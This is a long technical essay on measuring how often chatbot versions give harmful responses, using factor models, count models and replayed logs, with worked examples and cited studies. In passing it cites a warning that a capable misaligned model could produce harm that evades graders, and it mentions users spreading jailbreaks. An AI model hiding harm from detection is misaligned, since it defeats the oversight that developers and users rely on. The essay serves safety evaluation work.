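*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses such patterns to forecast how a new policy will perform. The estimator takes logged outcomes only from days that share a feature with the target day, such as the season or weekday, and reweights them towards the new policy's choices. A regression model accounts for the remaining differences. In simulations with a year of logs and eight recurring seasons, the method tracked changes in the second year better than competing methods. It did no better than them when the seasons had little influence on the outcome.

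Shimizu and colleagues also used the idea to choose recommendations on a video app, training on one month of logs and testing on the next. Their policy scored 1.67, against 1.48 for the best existing method. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.63 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance.

The method works only if the feature already occurs in the logs. A month of logs includes about four Mondays but may not include an exam season. The longest of OpenAI's four samples, for GPT-5, runs from 7 August to 11 November, so none of the four covers one version for a whole school year.

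Some shocks have no earlier pattern. Users made about three million sexualised images in 11 days after the launch of an image-editing feature for Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate that SpaceDaily reported. Logs from before the launch could not have shown how users would respond to the feature. A developer knows the date of its own launch and can test the feature first. It knows neither the date nor the size of a news event, so the best it can do is give the harm rate for several values of the factor, such as 21 and 33 for group C.

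### Combining replay with a panel forecast

Replay produces the new version's responses only for past weeks, but a factor forecast could extend the analysis to future weeks. The combination described below is based on reasoning and has no published results.

The most similar published method is in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020), which estimates how a new policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and extends it to future episodes. Chandak and colleagues state that the method requires performance to change smoothly and for reasons unrelated to the policy's actions. Shimizu and colleagues object that a curve fitted only to time extrapolates badly, and in their simulations it failed in some seasons. Chandak and colleagues also have to reweight old actions, which a replay avoids because the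 new version writes its own responses.

The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Run the labelled replay described earlier to get a panel of new-version harm rates by group and week.
2. Fit intercepts, loadings and factors to this panel.
3. Forecast each factor as a calendar pattern plus an autoregression for the remainder. Deb and colleagues split the factors in a similar way in one of their simulations.
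4. Calculate each group's forecast rate, a_i + λ_i′f, in the target week.
5. Multiply each rate by the group's expected share of responses, and add up the results.

Because one version answers all the prefixes, the developer can use logs from several old versions without a break in the series at each release. OpenAI's samples from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 span almost six months, compared with seven weeks for GPT-5.2 alone. Williams and colleagues had to choose between a long window of traffic and a recent one. A panel model could use both, with the older weeks helping to estimate how the factors change over time and the latest weeks their current level. But the older prefixes would still contain earlier versions' replies, and the loadings may have drifted since.

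To see how much the last three steps can matter, return to the version that keeps the old intercepts and half of the old sensitivity. Its rates are 10 + f in group A, 20 + 5f in B and 15 + 3f in C. The overall forecast depends on both the factor and the user mix:

| Share of responses | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each group | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| Half for B, a quarter each for A and C | 19.8 | 26.8 |

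A pooled replay of weeks 1 to 4 with equal shares would give 18, because the factor averages 1 over those weeks. If the factor then rose to 3 and B grew to half of all traffic, the true rate would be almost 50% higher, mostly because of the change in the factor.

Each assumption has a test that the developer could run on a past release, using the version that it released then as the "new" one:

| Assumption | Test |
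|---|---|
| The replay environment matches the live product | Replay the released version on its own conversations and compare each group's rate with the logs |
| Each group makes the same kinds of request after the release | Replay the released version on the group's conversations from before and after the release, and compare the two rates |
| A few factors with constant loadings describe the panel | Fit the early weeks, then predict each group's later weeks from the other groups' rates in those weeks |
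| The factors keep moving as they did before | Forecast each past week from the weeks before it, and compare the errors with those from repeating the last rate |
| The release does not itself move the factors | Compare the forecast factors with those in groups that stayed on the older version |
| The developer can predict the user mix | Compare the forecast shares with the actual shares |

The assumption about requests looks especially likely to fail. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including more health and mental-health questions, and that the variety rose markedly after GPT-4o was released. Reweighting the groups does not correct for changes in what the same users ask, but it works better when the change comes from users joining or leaving. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that overall trends among users of Microsoft's Bing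 Copilot reflected differences between people who had started at different times. Grouping users by start date would capture such a trend.

The release could also change how the factors develop. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) illustrates this with walking and running. Performance at walking may decline in data collected mostly from running, but to forecast it, we need to know how it would change with actual walking. Similarly, if the old version's weak refusals encouraged people to share jailbreaks, the logs would show a rising factor that might stop rising under a stricter version. Replaying the new version on those weeks would still reproduce the rise in risky requests.

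After a past release, the developer can also find out which part of the forecast failed. It would first recalculate the forecast with the actual user shares, which shows how much of the error came from the user mix. It would then replace the forecast group rates with replayed rates from conversations after the release, which shows how much came from the factors, the loadings and the users' requests. The remaining error comes from the environment.

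The test is harder for some releases than for others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sample ends on 31 January and its GPT-5.4 sample starts on 12 March, so a test on that pair would have to forecast six to eight weeks ahead. GPT-5.1's sample starts the day after GPT-5's ends, so a test on that pair could use 14 weeks of logs to forecast one to four weeks ahead. But spreading 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over 50 groups and 14 weeks would leave fewer than 300 per group each week, so the developer would need far larger samples.

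Good forecasts for 50 groups in one week are also weak evidence that the factor forecast works, because a single lucky guess about a shared shock would make all 50 look accurate. The developer should therefore count weeks rather than groups when evaluating the factor forecast. If, over many past weeks, it is no more accurate than repeating the last replayed rate, the developer should leave it out and adjust only for the user mix.

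## Opioid deaths: rare events, thin cells and imperfect labels

The methods described so far start from a table of harm rates. When harm is rare, chance can account for most of the differences between the table's cells, and a factor model fitted to them will partly describe that chance variation. Epidemiologists have the same problem with deaths from a single cause. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* includes a study of whether legalising recreational cannabis changed opioid mortality in American states. The researchers fitted the same factor estimator to the raw death rates and to estimates of the underlying rates. The calculations for harm logs below are based on reasoning from such models, not on reported results.

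### A factor model of underlying rates

The data cover 46 jurisdictions from 1999 to 2019. Six states legalised recreational cannabis in that time, which gives 20 state-years under the new policy. The researchers model the number of deaths in state i and year t as

Y_it ~ Poisson(E_it exp(Z_it)),

where E_it is the population and Z_it is the logarithm of the underlying death rate. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent rare events, and its variance equals its mean. The table of Z_it values is the *latent panel*, so called because nobody observes it. The analysis has four steps:

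1. Fit the count model to the state-years without legal recreational cannabis. Each log rate combines a state effect, a year effect, the effects of four other policies, and a departure specific to that state and year, which tends to persist into the next year. In one variant, neighbouring states also tend to have similar departures.
2. Draw 16,000 complete latent panels from the fitted model. Each is a set of underlying rates that is plausible given the recorded deaths.
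3. Apply Xu's method to each panel separately, with new factors and loadings every time, and impute the log rates the six states would have had without legalisation.
4. Convert the imputed log rates into deaths, add chance variation, and subtract the result from the recorded deaths.

A small state's underlying rate is uncertain, so it varies a lot between draws. The factors, loadings and estimated effect then vary too, and the final interval includes that uncertainty. Smoothing the table once and fitting a single factor model would leave it out.

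The results, in deaths per 100,000 people, were:

| Input to the factor model | Prediction error | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw death rates | 1.91 | −0.25 | −2.79 to 2.30 |
| Count model | 1.88 | −0.95 | −4.20 to 1.04 |
| Count model that pools neighbouring states | 1.66 | −0.62 | −3.53 to 1.36 |

The count model alone barely improved the predictions, while pooling neighbouring states reduced the error by 13%. The conclusion about cannabis is the same in each row, because every interval includes zero. The researchers measured prediction error by pretending that the six states had legalised cannabis three to six years earlier, so the comparison depends on only six states and even the larger improvement is uncertain. In another of their cases, which covered Swedish traffic deaths, a count model without geographic pooling reduced the error of a related estimator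 from 0.91 to 0.52, so the benefit of a count model varies a lot between datasets.

A factor model of logarithms assumes that a shock multiplies a group's rate instead of adding to it. Shocks add in the three-group example, so a one-factor model of the logarithms is slightly wrong. For week 5, it imputes old-version rates of 15.6 in group A and 50.9 in group B, when the true rates are 16 and 50. But it can never impute a negative harm rate, which a model of raw rates can do for a group with very little harm.

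Pooling neighbours can also make the estimated counterfactual worse. In simulations with 60 units and as much noise as signal, pooling reduced the typical error in an observed cell from 1.00 to 0.65 when the units' loadings had no geographic pattern. But the error in the average counterfactual rose from 0.20 to 0.31, because pooling also removed some of the real differences that the factor model relies on. When the loadings had a geographic pattern, pooling lowered the counterfactual error from 0.17 to 0.14.

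User groups have no map to show which ones are neighbours. A developer could treat groups with the same language or main use as neighbours, but a good fit to the observed cells is not enough to justify this choice. The developer should test it by hiding known cells and predicting them with the whole procedure.

### Thirty-five harmful responses in 200 cells

Opioid deaths are common compared with many AI harms. At 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a state of one million has about 100 deaths a year, with a counting error of 10%. A panel of AI harms can have far fewer events per cell. At 5 harmful responses per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 responses contains about 35. If the developer splits the sample evenly into 50 user groups and 4 weeks, each of the 200 cells has 3,500 responses and an expected 0.175 harmful ones.

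Even if every group had the same true rate of 5 per 100,000, about 168 cells would have no harmful responses, 29 would have one and 3 would have two or more. The measured rate would be 0 in most cells and 29 per 100,000 in a cell with one harmful response.

Principal component analysis always produces a leading component, even from pure noise. In a table of this size with no factors, that component would typically account for more than a third of the variation, and a developer could easily mistake it for a shared shock.

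*Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* (Landa, Zhang and Kluger, 2021) describes a standard way to separate the two. The size of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a large table with m rows and n columns, noise with standard deviation σ produces patterns of size up to about σ(√m + √n). Here σ is √0.175, or 0.42, so the limit is about 3.8.

Suppose a real shock raises harm by 50% in half of the groups and lowers it by 50% in the others, and the two halves swap every week. The size of this pattern is 0.5 × 0.175 × √200, or about 1.2, a third of what noise alone can produce. The shock's size grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the noise grows only with the square root, so the two would be equal at about 6.6 million responses. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* bounds the error in the estimated factors, but the bound holds only if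 the noise is less than half the size of the weakest factor, which would take about 26 million responses. These figures are rough because the noise formula is for large tables and this table has only four columns.

The formula also assumes equal noise in every cell, which is false if groups differ in size. Landa and colleagues therefore rescale the rows and columns until the average noise variance in each is 1, then count the patterns larger than √m + √n. In their simulated 300-by-1,000 table of counts with ten factors, the raw data had no clear cut-off, but ten patterns stood out after rescaling. A developer could run this check before fitting a factor model, though the supporting theory requires expected counts well above zero.

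### Coarser groups

The simplest remedy is to use fewer, larger cells. For the same 700,000 responses:

| Groups × periods | Expected harmful responses per cell | Chance that a cell has none | Counting error relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 4 | 0.175 | 84% | 239% |
| 10 × 4 | 0.875 | 42% | 107% |
| 5 × 4 | 1.75 | 17% | 76% |
| 5 × 1 | 7 | 0.1% | 38% |

Combining users into groups large enough to fill the cells reasonably well leaves too few groups for a useful panel. Five groups is far fewer than the 40 donors that Xu recommends, and each group mixes users who may respond differently to shocks.

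The better solution is to grade more responses. Getting 10 harmful responses per cell in a panel of 50 groups and 10 weeks takes 5,000 harmful responses, which at this rate means grading 100 million responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models receive billions of queries a day, so a large developer has enough responses. The main limit is the cost of grading them.

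The developer could also use the data to choose which units to combine. Pigini, Pionati and Valentini (2025), in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models*, sort units into clusters and estimate one effect per cluster instead of one per unit. This helps with *complete separation*, which occurs when a unit's outcomes are all the same. If a group has no harmful responses, a logistic model's fit keeps improving as that group's intercept falls, so the intercept has no finite estimate and analysts usually drop the group. In the 200-cell panel, the expected number of harmful responses per group is 0.7 over the four weeks, and about half of the 50 groups would have none. Dropping them would leave only groups that were unlucky or really riskier. But clustering on such noisy harm rates would also sort groups largely by luck, so the developer should form the clusters from more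 common behaviour, such as the topics people ask about.

### Count and logistic factor models

A count model keeps the empty cells and gives them the right weight. If cell (i, t) has n_it responses and y_it of them are harmful, the model chooses intercepts, loadings and factors to maximise

Σ [y_it z_it − n_it exp(z_it)], with z_it = a_i + λ_i′f_t.

Here exp(z_it) is the harm rate. A cell with 3,500 responses is 84% as likely to contain no harms at a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as at a rate of 5. In this model, an empty cell is therefore weak evidence of a low rate, whereas in least squares it counts as a measured rate of zero. A logistic model is similar but uses individual responses, with the probability of harm set to 1/(1 + exp(−z_it)). The two models are nearly identical when harms are rare.

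Researchers have seldom used these models because they are hard to compute. The sum can have many local peaks, and an ordinary search may stop at the wrong one. Zeleneev and Zhang (2025), in *Tractable Estimation of Nonlinear Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects*, solve this in two steps. They first replace the fixed number of factors with a penalty on complexity, which removes the false peaks. They then search the original problem, starting from that solution. They prove that in large panels this gives the same answer as finding the highest peak directly, and they provide software that handled simulated panels of 1,000 units and 200 periods.

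The theory requires many groups and many periods. Each group and each week has its own parameters, and errors in estimating them bias the other estimates. Analysts can correct this bias in large panels, but four weeks is far too few. *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) offers another way to calculate intervals, but it assumes the number of factors is known, and a developer with thin cells would be especially unsure of that number.

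A count model also cannot supply information that the data lack. Vega and Nethery (2023), in *Spatio-temporal quasi-experimental methods for rare disease outcomes*, simulated disease counts in 29 counties over 15 years, with six counties treated from the ninth year. They set the underlying rate near 670 per 100,000 for a common disease and near 90 for a rare one. The average percentage error in the imputed counts or rates was:

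| Method | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's method on raw rates | 14.1% | 31.9% |
| Count model, three factors, no pooling | 10.5% | 32.8% |
| Count model, three factors, pooled across neighbours and years | 10.3% | 28.9% |

Most methods had errors two to three times as large for the rare disease as for the common one. For the rare disease, the count model without pooling was no better than Xu's method, and pooling improved the result only modestly. This fits the opioid results, where the count model alone also helped very little.

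Vega and Nethery then studied a programme that required cleaner petrol in parts of the United States from 1995. They estimated that it reduced lymphoma in children and young adults by 1.00 case per 100,000 (95% interval 0.57 to 1.40), but their results for childhood leukaemia were inconclusive. They advise against reporting effects for single counties because they are too unstable. A developer could likewise fit a model to many groups but report only averages over large sets of them.

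### Probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels

A single label is weak evidence of how likely a prompt is to cause harm, because a prompt that leads to harm once in 1,000 tries will usually get the same label as one that never does. If the developer can still run the model version, it can replay each prompt many times and estimate the probability of a harmful response. The cell's harm rate is then the average of these probabilities.

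The benefit depends on how harm is spread across prompts. In each row below, the harm rate is 5 per 100,000 and the cell has 3,500 prompts. Errors are per 100,000, and the last column assumes the developer has measured every probability exactly.

| Prompts that can lead to harm | Chance of harm on each | Typical error with labels | Typical error with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.005% | 12 | 0 |
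| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 12 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% | 12 | 12 |

If a few prompts always produce harm, sampling them repeatedly doesn't improve the estimate, because the only remaining error comes from which prompts happen to be in the cell. The method helps most when many prompts each carry a small risk.

Measuring a small probability by simple repetition takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often. They weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the copy, which makes the estimate correct on average. Their estimates matched those from simple repetition but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

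Even so, 500 samples for each of 700,000 prompts would be 350 million responses. A developer would have to reserve the method for prompts flagged as risky by a screen that takes less compute, and take a lighter sample of the rest so that the average still included them.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. One prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar ones, so a cell still needs many. But with estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they could predict how likely the worst of the remaining requests was to exceed a given probability of harm.

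These tests used fairly small models, single responses, and requests that were either harmful or designed to elicit a particular fault. They don't show how much the method would save on ordinary traffic. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

### Gaps that depend on harm

In computer science, *matrix completion* means filling in the empty cells of a low-rank table. Its standard theory assumes that cells are missing completely at random. *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (Athey, Bayati and colleagues, 2017) extends that theory to panels in which units switch at different dates and never switch back. The estimate is a table that is close to the observed cells and has a small sum of singular values (the sizes of its component patterns).

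This extension still requires an assumption about why cells are missing. The decision to switch may depend on the systematic part of a unit's outcomes but not on the remaining shocks. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* explains that this condition is much the same as for Xu's method.

Choi and Yuan (2023), in *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random*, bound the error in the worst cell rather than the average one. With N units and T₀ complete early periods, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/min(√N, √T₀), ignoring logarithms. With 50 groups and 10 early weeks, the number of weeks limits the bound, so adding groups would not improve it. The result also requires the factors to vary enough in the early weeks and the noise to be small relative to the weakest factor, and the 200-cell panel fails the noise condition.

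These methods deal with empty cells, but users can also drop out of harm logs while their cell still looks full. Someone who has had a disturbing exchange may leave or stop sharing data, and the developer may ban an account for misuse. Suppose 10% of a group's responses go to high-risk users, with a harm rate of 55 per 100,000, and the rest have a rate of 5. The group's overall rate is 10. If half of the high-risk responses disappear from the logs, the measured rate falls to 7.6, although the model has not changed. If this happens just after a release, the panel estimate of the new version's effect will wrongly include the fall.

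The correct response depends on whether those users left the product or only stopped sharing data. If they left, 7.6 is the true rate for the people who remain, and the rate changed because the mix of users changed. If they only stopped sharing data, they are still using the model, and the true rate is still 10. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT samples contain only people who share their data, so their check after release could not have detected users who kept using the model but stopped sharing.

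A developer can correct for some composition changes by grouping users by their risk before the release and holding each group's share fixed. Vega and Nethery made a similar adjustment for the share of Hispanic children, who have a higher risk of these cancers and whose numbers were probably changing differently in the treated counties. But the correction works only for recorded traits, and within the high-risk group, the users who leave may be worse affected than those who stay.

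When some users stop sharing data, the developer may still know how much traffic is missing and can use that to calculate a range for the group's true harm rate. If the missing share is m and its harm rate is R, the true rate is (1 − m) × (measured rate) + mR. In the example, where m is about 5%, the true rate would be about 7 per 100,000 if the missing responses were harmless and about 12 per 100,000 if their rate were 100 per 100,000. A difference between versions that is smaller than the width of this range could come entirely from the missing users.

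### False flags and missed harm

Harm labels contain errors too. If p is the true harm rate, s is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and u is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

q = s p + u(1 − p).

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the grader catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. The grader is 99.99% accurate on harmless responses, but it still adds about 10 false flags per 100,000 responses. The measured rate is then about 20 per 100,000, and about half of the flags are false.

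A constant false-flag rate cancels out when the developer subtracts one version's rate from the other's, although it distorts their ratio. The comparison fails if the false-flag rate differs between versions. A new model might receive 20 false flags per 100,000 responses instead of 10 because it writes longer answers or discusses dangers more openly. The measured harm rate would then rise from 20 to 30 per 100,000 with no change in actual harm. In the three-group example, those 10 extra false flags per 100,000 would change the new version's apparent effect in group A from +4 to +14 and hide the improvement of 10 in group B.

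False flags can also look like a factor. After a violent news event, people may ask more harmless questions about violence, and the grader may wrongly flag more answers. Flags would rise more in groups that follow the news closely, just as they would if the event had caused real harm. More data would only make the model more likely to pick up this false factor.

The best way to check for false flags is to have people read the flagged responses. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 has about 70 correct flags and 70 false ones, so people could read all 140. This is better than subtracting an average false-flag rate, because it leaves only the random variation in the number of harmful responses, a typical error of about 8. Subtraction leaves the variation in all 140 flags, a typical error of about 12. The readers should not know which version wrote each response, and the developer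 should report the share of false flags separately for each version. There are too few flags to estimate that share for every group and week.

Missed harm is much harder to measure. If the grader misses 20% of harmful responses, the sample contains 14 that it didn't flag, or one in every 50,000 unflagged responses. Finding them by reading at random would be impractical. A second grader with a lower threshold could select suspicious responses for people to read, but harm that both graders miss would stay hidden. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that evades detection.

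Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling doesn't solve either problem, because it measures the probability of a flag rather than harm. If the false-flag rate is 1 in 10,000, a completely harmless prompt will appear to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, however many responses the developer samples.

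## Economic series with unstable loadings: how much user drift the method can bear

A factor model estimates each group's loadings from old logs and applies them to later weeks. But users find new uses for a chatbot, learn to get around its refusals or lose interest in trying. A group may therefore respond more strongly to a new jailbreak in June than it would have in March, and an estimate that relies on the March loading would then be wrong.

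Economists have the same problem with national statistics. Around 1984, American output and inflation became steadier, and many economic series changed how they moved with the others. *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* (Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2012) works out how much change in the loadings principal component analysis can withstand. The results are reassuring about the factors but less so about the counterfactual for any one group, which also depends on that group's own loading. As before, the applications to harm rates are inference.

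### Drift that averages out

Bates and colleagues write each loading as its starting value plus a deviation:

λ_it = λ_i0 + h ξ_it,

where ξ_it is the pattern of change and h is its size. An analyst who assumes constant loadings leaves h ξ_it′f_t in the error term. It does little damage there if the groups drift in unrelated directions.

To see why, suppose there is one factor and the analyst knows the starting loadings. Regressing one week's readings on those loadings gives an estimate of the factor, and drift changes that estimate by the proportion

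Σ λ_i0 (λ_it − λ_i0) / Σ λ_i0².

If 50 donor groups start with a loading of 6 and each then moves by about 2 in a random direction, the estimated factor is typically off by (2/6)/√50, or about 5%. If all 50 move up by 2, the estimate is too high by a third.

In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the loadings. With constant loadings, the mean squared error of the estimated factors shrinks in proportion to 1/min(N, T), where N is the number of series and T the number of periods. The table gives the amounts of drift at which Bates and colleagues show that this rate still holds. It also gives the much smaller amounts at which the usual criteria still find the right number of factors.

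| Change in the loadings | Limit for estimating the factors | Limit for finding their number |
|---|---|---|
| New independent noise every period | Noise of any fixed size | Noise of order 1/min(√N, √T) |
| Independent random walks | Steps of order 1/min(N^¼ T^½, T^¾) | Steps of order 1/min(T, √(NT)) |
| One lasting shift in some of the series | About √N series | About max(N/T, 1) series |

In a random walk, the loading takes a random step each period and keeps its new value. The estimated factors still converge, though perhaps more slowly, if the steps shrink faster than 1/√T as the number of periods, T, grows. Random steps add up to about √T times the size of one step, so the total drift over the sample must become small. Earlier theory required steps of order 1/T, which is ten times stricter at 100 periods.

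For 50 groups and 52 weeks, √N is about 7 and max(N/T, 1) is 1. These limits leave out unknown constants, so a developer can't conclude that 7 drifting groups are safe and 8 are not.

### Simulations based on American data

To choose realistic amounts of drift, Bates and colleagues used an earlier study of 144 quarterly American series from 1959 to 2006. In that study, the mean squared change in the loadings between the periods before and after 1984 was 21% of their mean square in the earlier period. Bates and colleagues simulated a break of roughly that size, with five true factors, and then chose random walks and independent noise that did similar damage in a benchmark panel.

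The table shows their results for factors that change slowly, as shared trends in harm would. R² is the share of variation in the estimated factors that the true factors explain. In these results, the analyst knows that there are five factors.

| Loadings | R², 50 series × 50 periods | Factors found | R², 200 series × 200 periods | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
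| One break | 0.94 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 5.1 |
| Random walks | 0.94 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 8.3 |
| Independent noise | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.7 |

The break hardly matters, although it shifts the loadings of nearly half the series in the smaller panel and a quarter in the larger one. When the loadings follow random walks, the factors can still be estimated well, but the standard criterion gets their number wrong, selecting 8.3 factors on average in the larger panel instead of 5. In the smaller panel, which is about the size of a year of weekly logs for 50 groups, the criterion selects too few factors even when the loadings are constant.

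The R² of 0.94 for random walks in the smaller panel is probably inflated, because over 50 periods five slowly moving series can fit almost any other slow series by chance. The R² stays at 0.94 even when the drift is increased by three-quarters.

In theory, independent noise in the loadings is the easiest kind of drift for the method to tolerate, but it does the most damage in these simulations. This is partly because, with slow factors, the simulation shrinks the typical starting loading from 0.45 to about 0.2 but keeps the noise at 0.4. Bates and colleagues say that the results arguably overstate the problem. With factors that do not persist, the smaller panel's R² is 0.86. Still, a developer should not assume that noise in the loadings will average out across 50 groups. Some of the weekly variation that Williams and colleagues saw in ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates could be noise of this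 kind.

Extra factors did little harm to forecasts. In the larger panel with random-walk loadings, forecasts from the estimated factors stayed very close to those from the true factors. However, the variable that Bates and colleagues forecast always responds to the factors in the same way, whereas a group that has just received a new version may not.

### How a break creates extra factors

Suppose the loadings change once, in week D, from λ_i1 to λ_i2. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) shows how to rewrite the model with constant loadings:

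λ_it′f_t = λ_i1′[f_t × 1(t < D)] + λ_i2′[f_t × 1(t ≥ D)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each original factor has become two, one that stops at the break and one that starts there. Econometricians call these *pseudo-factors*. They fit the data perfectly well, but they describe a change in the groups as though it were an additional shock.

*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) puts the number of pseudo-factors after one break between r and 2r, where r is the number of true factors. The number stays at r if the new loadings are combinations of the old ones. For example, *Identification and estimation of a large factor model with structural instability* (Baltagi, Kao and Wang, 2017) points out that a model in which every loading doubles is the same as one in which the loadings stay constant and the factors double. *Taxonomy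 and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) extends the idea to several breaks. With m breaks, the same rewriting can turn r factors into as many as (m + 1)r.

A steady trend has a similar effect. If λ_it = λ_i + δ_i t, then

λ_it′f_t = λ_i′f_t + δ_i′(t f_t),

so the panel has up to 2r factors, f_t and t f_t, with constant loadings λ_i and δ_i. In the three-group example, f_t is 0, 1, 2 and 1 over the first four weeks, and t f_t is 0, 2, 6 and 4. The correlation between them is 0.95, so a little noise would make it very hard to tell a large loading from a growing one. The distinction matters in week 5, when f_t is 3 and t f_t is 15.

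Both rewritings work because all the groups share the timing of the change. If every group drifts independently, the drift adds ξ_it f_t to group i's row, and no row is a combination of the others. Fifty groups then need 50 extra factors. The panel no longer has low rank, and the donors' drift contains no information about any other group's.

Slow independent drift can still look like a few factors. If 50 unrelated random walks all start at zero, one smooth curve accounts for about 81% of their expected variation, because random walks tend to wander away from where they began. This helps explain why the criterion found too many factors in the simulations with random walks. Although such a curve describes past drift, it can't be used to predict each group's next step.

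American economic data may contain many pseudo-factors. *A Robust Residual-Based Test for Structural Changes in Factor Models* (2024) finds that a model with constant loadings needs eight factors, while a criterion that allows the loadings to vary selects two. These counts come from different procedures, so the size of the gap is only suggestive, but most of the paper's tests also reject constant loadings in models with seven or fewer factors.

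A developer can tolerate a few pseudo-factors if the break happened well before the release. The developer can then use the donors to estimate how the pseudo-factors moved, and each group's weeks between the break and the release to estimate how strongly that group responded. A break at the moment of release creates a pseudo-factor that is zero in every earlier week, so those weeks can't be used to estimate a group's response to it. *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) notes that interactive fixed-effects models have to rule out a factor "turning on" only after treatment.

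### Three changes in week 5

In the three-group example, A and B receive the new version in week 5, and C stays on the old one. The true factor is 3, and the new version's rates in A and B are 20 and 40. In this variant, some of the loadings also change that week, for reasons unrelated to the release.

If only C's loading rises, from 6 to 8, C's reading is 15 + 8 × 3 = 39. The developer still assumes a loading of 6 and infers a factor of (39 − 15)/6 = 4. The imputed old-version rates are then 18 in A and 60 in B, although the true rates are 16 and 50. The new version's estimated effect is +2 in A and −20 in B, while the true effects are +4 and −10.

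If all three loadings rise by a third, C's reading is again 39, and the developer again infers a factor of 4. This time the imputed rates of 18 and 60 are correct, because the errors in the factor and the loadings cancel when the two are multiplied.

Finally, suppose that only A's loading doubles, from 2 to 4. C's reading is 33, so the inferred factor is 3 and the imputed rate in A is 16. But A's users have become more responsive to the shock, so the old version's rate would have been 10 + 4 × 3 = 22. The estimated effect is +4, while the true effect is −2. The developer would conclude that the new version is worse for A when it is better.

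| Change in week 5 | C's reading | Effect in A, estimated | Effect in A, true | Effect in B, estimated | Effect in B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | +4 | +4 | −10 | −10 |
| C's loading rises by a third | 39 | +2 | +4 | −20 | −10 |
| All loadings rise by a third | 39 | +2 | +2 | −20 | −20 |
| A's loading doubles | 33 | +4 | −2 | −10 | −10 |

The developer sees only C's reading and the new version's rates, which are 20 and 40 in every row. The logs are therefore the same whether A's loading doubles or nothing changes. They are also the same whether the rise by a third affects C alone or every group.

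More donors would solve the problem with C. If only C had drifted, the other donors would still imply a factor of 3, and C would stand out. More donors would not help with A, because no other group shows what A's users would have done on the old version.

### Why drift in a switched group looks like an effect

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference*, describe exactly which changes are harmless. They compare each unit's average outcome before and after an intervention. In the notation used here, the change in group i's average is

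effect_i + λ_i′θ + b_i + noise.

The term λ_i′θ is the part of the change that the old loadings can explain, where θ is the same for all groups, and b_i is the part due to any drift that they cannot explain. Only the sum of effect_i and b_i appears in the data, so He and colleagues conclude that no method can separate the two without further assumptions. In group A, a true effect of −2 and a drift of +6 add up to the +4 that the developer reports.

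The drift is harmless if b_i is zero for every group, which happens when the new loadings are combinations of the old ones. In the example, C's old-version rate has so far been the average of A's and B's. When all loadings rise by a third, it still is, because 39 is the average of 18 and 60. When A's loading doubles, the average of A's and B's rates is 36, but C's rate is 33. The developer could check whether C's rate is still the average only by observing A and B on the old version in week 5.

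Harmless drift need not be proportional. Suppose each group's loading grows by a fifth of its intercept, to 4 in A, 14 in B and 9 in C. The old-version rates in week 5 are then 22, 62 and 42, so C is still the average of A and B. A method that predicts one group as a weighted average of others, such as synthetic interventions, would still work. The calculation from C alone would fail, because it requires fixed intercepts and loadings that all grow in the same proportion.

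He and colleagues also allow loadings that fluctuate around a stable value after the intervention, if the fluctuations are unrelated to the factors. If A's loading is about 1 above or below its stable value each week and the factor stays at 3, a single week's estimate is off by about 3 per 100,000, and the average over nine weeks is off by about 1.

The same reasoning applies across groups. If 25 switched groups drift independently, the error in their average effect is about a fifth of the error in one group's effect. A developer worried about drift should trust averages over many groups more than a ranking of the groups. Averaging doesn't help if the switched groups all drift in one direction, as might happen if the developer released the new version to its most enthusiastic users first.

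Bai and Wang's method also cannot separate drift from the new version's effect, because its estimate of that effect includes any change in A's loading at the release.

### How fast chatbot use changes

Nobody seems to have measured loadings in harm logs, but several studies have measured changes in use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages more than tripled and other messages grew eightfold, so the share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%.

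Most of this shift came from changes within each cohort of users (people who joined at about the same time) rather than from differences between new and old users. Grouping ChatGPT users by start date would therefore leave most of the shift inside the groups, where it can change the loadings. The same grouping would have captured the trends in the Bing Copilot logs.

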